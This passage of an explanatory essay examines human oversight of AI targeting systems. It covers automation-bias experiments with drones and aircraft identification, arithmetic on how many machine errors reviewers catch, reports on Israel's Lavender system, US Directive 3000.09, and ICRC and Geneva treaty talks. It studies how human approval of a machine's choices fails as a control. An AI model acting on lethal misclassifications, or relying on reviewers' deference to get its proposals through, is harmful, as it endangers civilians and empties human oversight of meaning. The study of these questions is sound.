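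This depends on the log being complete. If the army has replaced the program since the strike, or the aircraft saved only the final images, the reruns may test a different decision. A loitering munition that blew itself up after losing its radio link would leave Hale almost nothing to rerun. He also has to rely on whoever kept the log, who may work for the army that launched the attack or the company that built the agent.

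The agent can readily say it will check which road a remark is about, but Hale has no reason to treat that as a promise. The engineers can add the check to its instructions and run the case another 200 times. If the number of attacks falls to five, that is direct evidence of how the new version behaves in this situation, and the army can install it in every aircraft by morning. The result isn't evidence of how the new version handles other misleading remarks, and somebody has to make sure the next update doesn't undo the change. The soldier may learn to ask what a report refers to before acting on it, even with reports of quite different kinds, but Hale can't test that beforehand.

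### Evidence and commitment

The reasons people give are both evidence about a decision and a commitment for the future, and they can succeed as one but fail as the other. The soldier's account was decent evidence of what she had weighed but poor evidence of what else had influenced her. Her commitment may still be useful, because she can apply it to new cases and other people can enforce it. The agent's written reasons gave Hale ideas about what to test, but most of the evidence came from the reruns. The engineers and commanders who changed the agent's instructions made the commitment, and they are the people others can hold to it.

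A commander can't tell from a single explanation whether a soldier will act on it. But if she says that she fires only after seeing someone bury something, he can check her next twenty decisions against that. He also knows from her explanation which parts of her record matter, such as whether she holds fire when a man has a spade but nothing to bury. If her decisions repeatedly fit what she says, he has grounds to trust her in new situations. He could check a machine's explanations the same way, though he would have to start again whenever an update changed how it decides.

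## A human who approves the machine's choice

The loitering munition over the road could instead send the man's picture to an operator when its classifier gives him a score of 0.87, and attack only if she agrees. Many governments want a person involved in such decisions, hoping to combine the machine's consistency with the operator's knowledge of everyday things such as bicycles and summer evenings. But if she approves whatever appears on the screen, the farmer's life still depends on the classifier. Her knowledge affects the decision only if she uses it to form her own judgement and acts on that judgement when it differs from the machine's.

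Psychologists call the danger automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should have made them question it. An operator may approve a strike on a farmer because the screen labels him a mine-layer, or overlook a real mine-layer because the screen doesn't label him.

### Advice from a robot that was guessing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people abandon their own judgement when a machine disagrees. In the first experiment, 135 people flew twelve simulated drone missions. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. On each mission, eight aerial pictures appeared for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian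 symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. It wasn't analysing the pictures, and it disagreed with people half the time, whether or not they were right. A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 Americans and three virtual robots.

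| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to kill, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their minds, so the loss of accuracy over all twelve missions was only about half as large as the table suggests. Even so, after a disagreement, people in the second experiment were less accurate than if they had tossed a coin. Their first choice was usually right, so the robot, which disagreed at random, was usually wrong when it contradicted them.

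Physical presence and a human appearance made little difference to the machine's influence. In the first experiment, a robot standing in the room had no more influence than one projected on a wall. In the second, people changed their identifications in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid.

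Changing one's mind in this situation isn't always a mistake. Those who did so had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who didn't, and an unsure person has some reason to listen to a second opinion. But nobody had given them evidence that the robot's opinion was worth having. In the second experiment they nevertheless rated its ability at the task as 3.8 out of 5 and their own as 2.9. They trusted it because it seemed competent, much as one trusts a tested machine, but they had never seen it tested. They also never learned which answers were right, so even after twelve missions they couldn't tell how accurate the robot was.

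The experiments had no human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a person who was guessing. The task also tested memory, and Holbrook and colleagues say it does not resemble real targeting. They call for studies of soldiers and police. People were less willing to abandon a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which is mildly encouraging for the farmer because a machine's advice may be less likely to persuade someone to kill than to persuade them not to.

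### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) did include human advisers in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The researchers compared them with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

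After five practice rounds, each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. Participants read that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

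| How often people changed their answer | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Wrong advice from an AI, easier rounds only (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Both groups responded similarly to the AI and the human. Stated confidence made almost no difference to the public, but cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser. The last row matters most for automation bias, because participants could check the advice against a guide in the easier rounds. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

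These rates can't be compared with the much higher ones in the robot experiments, which count only cases where the adviser disagreed. The rates here also include cases where the adviser agreed, which gave participants no reason to switch. Elsewhere in their paper, Kahn and colleagues give overall switching rates about twice as high, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than either group's rate.

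The gap may come from military training, as the researchers hope, but the study can't show that. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the public answered three years earlier, when most people had less experience of AI.

The cadets paid attention to testing, as people should when their trust in a machine depends on evidence about its process. But in this experiment the description was uninformative, because the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A manufacturer that exaggerated its tests would more easily mislead reviewers like these.

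People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. The researchers report algorithm aversion in easier rounds with AI advice about 44 per cent of the time for cadets and 45 per cent for the public. But the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Cadets had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so many of these "rejections" probably came from people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

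### A thousand proposed targets

Whether approval protects anyone depends on how many of the machine's mistakes reviewers catch and how many correct proposals they reject. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 20 per cent of the wrong ones and cancel 5 per cent of the right ones. They stop 20 wrongful attacks, approve 80, and cancel 45 attacks that should have gone ahead. Of the 935 attacks they approve, 8.6 per cent are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review.

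Someone who cancelled every twentieth proposal without looking at it would stop about five wrongful attacks and, like the reviewers, 45 rightful ones. So the reviewers' judgement prevents only fifteen more wrongful attacks than chance would.

The reviewers' commander may not notice that they are helping. If she investigates the 65 cancellations, she will find that 45 were mistakes, and she may tell her staff to stop interfering. Whether that would be wise depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The reviewers cancel 2.25 rightful attacks for every wrongful one they prevent. That seems worthwhile if a mine-layer who escapes tonight will probably be back tomorrow, but not if a convoy is two minutes away.

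When the machine is more accurate, reviewers cancel more good proposals for each error they catch. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, the same reviewers catch two of them and cancel about fifty good ones. They would probably catch a smaller share, because people become less watchful when a machine is rarely wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Human review may therefore be most useful for machines that are too unreliable for armies to use.

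Stricter rules could save more people. Suppose operators had to judge every target before seeing the machine's verdict, and an attack went ahead only if both identified the target as an enemy. If operators were right 72 per cent of the time about enemies and civilians alike, roughly the accuracy of the initial answers in the first robot experiment, and their errors were independent of the machine's, they would prevent 72 per cent of the machine's mistaken attacks on civilians but also block 28 per cent of its attacks on enemies.

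| Review of 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong | Wrongful attacks approved | Rightful attacks cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Cancels every twentieth proposal unread | 95 | 45 |
| Catches 20%, cancels 5% of the right ones | 80 | 45 |
| Operator judges alone first, and both must agree | 28 | 252 |

The last row also assumes that the operator and the machine make unrelated mistakes. If the classifier mistakes a grey irrigation pipe for a mine, an operator who sees the same blurred frame may well do the same. A second check may add little when it relies on the same evidence as the first.

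### Giving the reviewer's reasons a chance

An operator therefore needs information besides the picture that misled the machine. She might radio the outpost, where the soldier can tell her that farmers here work late in summer. She might watch the last ten minutes of video instead of looking at one frame, and see the man arrive by bicycle. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to critically examine a machine's output and verify it independently.

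Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only if they ask. Such measures reduced overtrust in a study of planning healthy meals. But participants in the robot experiments had already given an answer, with as much time as they liked, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. They couldn't look at the symbols again, so they had only a faint memory to weigh against the robot's confident answer. Making people answer first may help more if a disagreement delays the attack until somebody finds new evidence.

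Reviewing 1,000 proposals takes one person about five and a half hours at twenty seconds each, and 167 hours at ten minutes each. A team of twenty could do the longer review in a little over eight hours. An army could assign that many people if its software saved enough work elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps to find and identify targets, needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. The people freed could review proposals carefully, but armies want these systems largely for speed. In this year's war with Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. If an army uses all the time it saves to find more targets, its reviewers have no more time for each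 one than before.

The operator must also be able to refuse. If she is distracted, a weapon that attacks unless she objects will kill the farmer, while one that needs her approval will not. Her superiors can weaken this power without changing the software, for instance by requiring a written explanation for refusals but not for approvals. She may still be wrong to refuse, and MacIntosh's doubts about reconsidering at the last moment apply to her too, but less so when she knows something the planner didn't.

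An army could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing proposals it knows to be wrong into an exercise and counting how many they reject. It should run the exercise at the pace of a real operation, late in a shift, after the machine has been right for hours. Without such figures, nobody knows whether reviewers catch 20 per cent of the errors or 70 per cent. A handler who decides before launch whether a weapon suits the place may have more time and better information than a reviewer who has already looked at hundreds of pictures that night.

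### Lavender

The best-known dispute about human approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly helped pick out suspected militants in Gaza. People approved the targets and carried out the attacks, so Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

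The army denied that it used AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they attribute how Lavender was used to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders would accept under their rules of engagement. They make the point in a footnote and set the wider controversy aside, so they are judging other people's reporting, not offering new evidence about particular strikes. The army's rule about independent examination also doesn't show how analysts applied it under pressure.

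If the officers' account is right, the review was close to worthless. With a 10 per cent error rate, 100 of every 1,000 proposals would be wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch only the errors in which the target was a woman, so it would miss a male teacher whom the system had mistaken for a fighter.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the reviewers may have had longer, but more time wouldn't necessarily have saved the teacher. Suppose commanders decide that a 90 per cent chance of being a militant is enough. An analyst can then spend an hour on each file, apply the standard faithfully, and still be wrong about one approval in ten. This wouldn't be automation bias, because she hasn't trusted the machine more than her instructions allow. Kahn and colleagues warn more generally that an army's standing procedures can require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, and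 that senior officers are then at fault. The people of Gaza would have had to trust those officers' reasons for setting the standard, which no reviewer could correct.

### What American policy requires

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which Kahn and colleagues still cited as American policy in May 2026, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though people often think it does. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise her judgement by choosing the road, the hours and the type of target, and then let the munition find the person to attack.

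The directive also requires realistic testing. A weapon should finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or request instructions from an operator. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The people who authorise or operate them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive therefore relies on process-based trust in the weapon and reasons-based trust in the commander, whose most important decisions may come before launch.

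Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are generally exempt from that senior review. The exemption makes sense if the operator is a real check on the machine. But if she catches only a fifth of its errors, her weapon could get less scrutiny than an autonomous one while killing nearly as many of the wrong people.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding international rules banning two kinds of autonomous weapon: unpredictable weapons, whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of using force, and anti-personnel weapons, which target people directly (Al-Monitor, 2026). The munition over the road would fall under the second ban however well it had done in tests, but an anti-radar weapon might be legal.

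The ICRC wants limits on targets, area and duration for the autonomous weapons it would not ban, partly so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. Its *Autonomous weapons* also proposes keeping these weapons away from civilians and civilian objects, and requiring that people can supervise them effectively and switch them off in time.

Under the ban on unpredictable weapons, a machine may be used only if its process is known. The ban on autonomous weapons that target people is stricter, because no degree of reliability would lift it. When the target is a person, the ICRC wants a human to decide, which means trusting human reasons. But neither ban would cover a weapon that proposes people as targets and waits for a human to approve them, since it isn't autonomous. The ICRC's position would therefore protect the farmer only if the person who approves the target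 has really thought about him.

### Geneva and meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments call what they want "meaningful human control". The phrase is popular partly because people can support it while disagreeing about what it means. Some think it requires a person to approve each attack, while others would accept a commander who understands the weapon and limits where it goes. The experiments suggest that an approver who can't check the machine's claim has less control than her power to approve attacks would imply, and that a commander who knows the weapon and the ground could have more control than she does. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the November talks in Geneva, used the phrase in its title to urge governments to act.

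Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. An expert group had spent years on a text, and its March draft recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). They therefore stay with people, perhaps including an operator who had ten seconds and no second source of information. It would be unfair to blame her alone for a mistake that her superiors gave her no real chance to catch.

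The August draft combined both grounds of trust by requiring human judgement and control and also requiring that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. ICRC (2026) welcomed both requirements. Kahn and colleagues report that a provisional text from 2025 had also directed governments to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Nearly sixty countries had endorsed a separate, non-binding declaration that calls for training against the same bias. Diplomats therefore know that a human reviewer may defer to the machine, but an instruction to reduce this bias doesn't specify how many errors the reviewer has to catch.

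In September the expert group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down. (Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.) At the November conference, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, any one country could block this. In Løvold's account, Russia objected in the early hours of November 21 to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". "Negotiate" became "elaborate", and the other phrase was deleted.

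The conference agreed to develop an instrument by 2028 but did not settle whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The mandate is based on neither ground of trust, because it doesn't specify what the instrument must require of weapons or of the people who use them. Until governments agree on that, each army can decide for itself whether twenty seconds of review and a click to approve count as human control.
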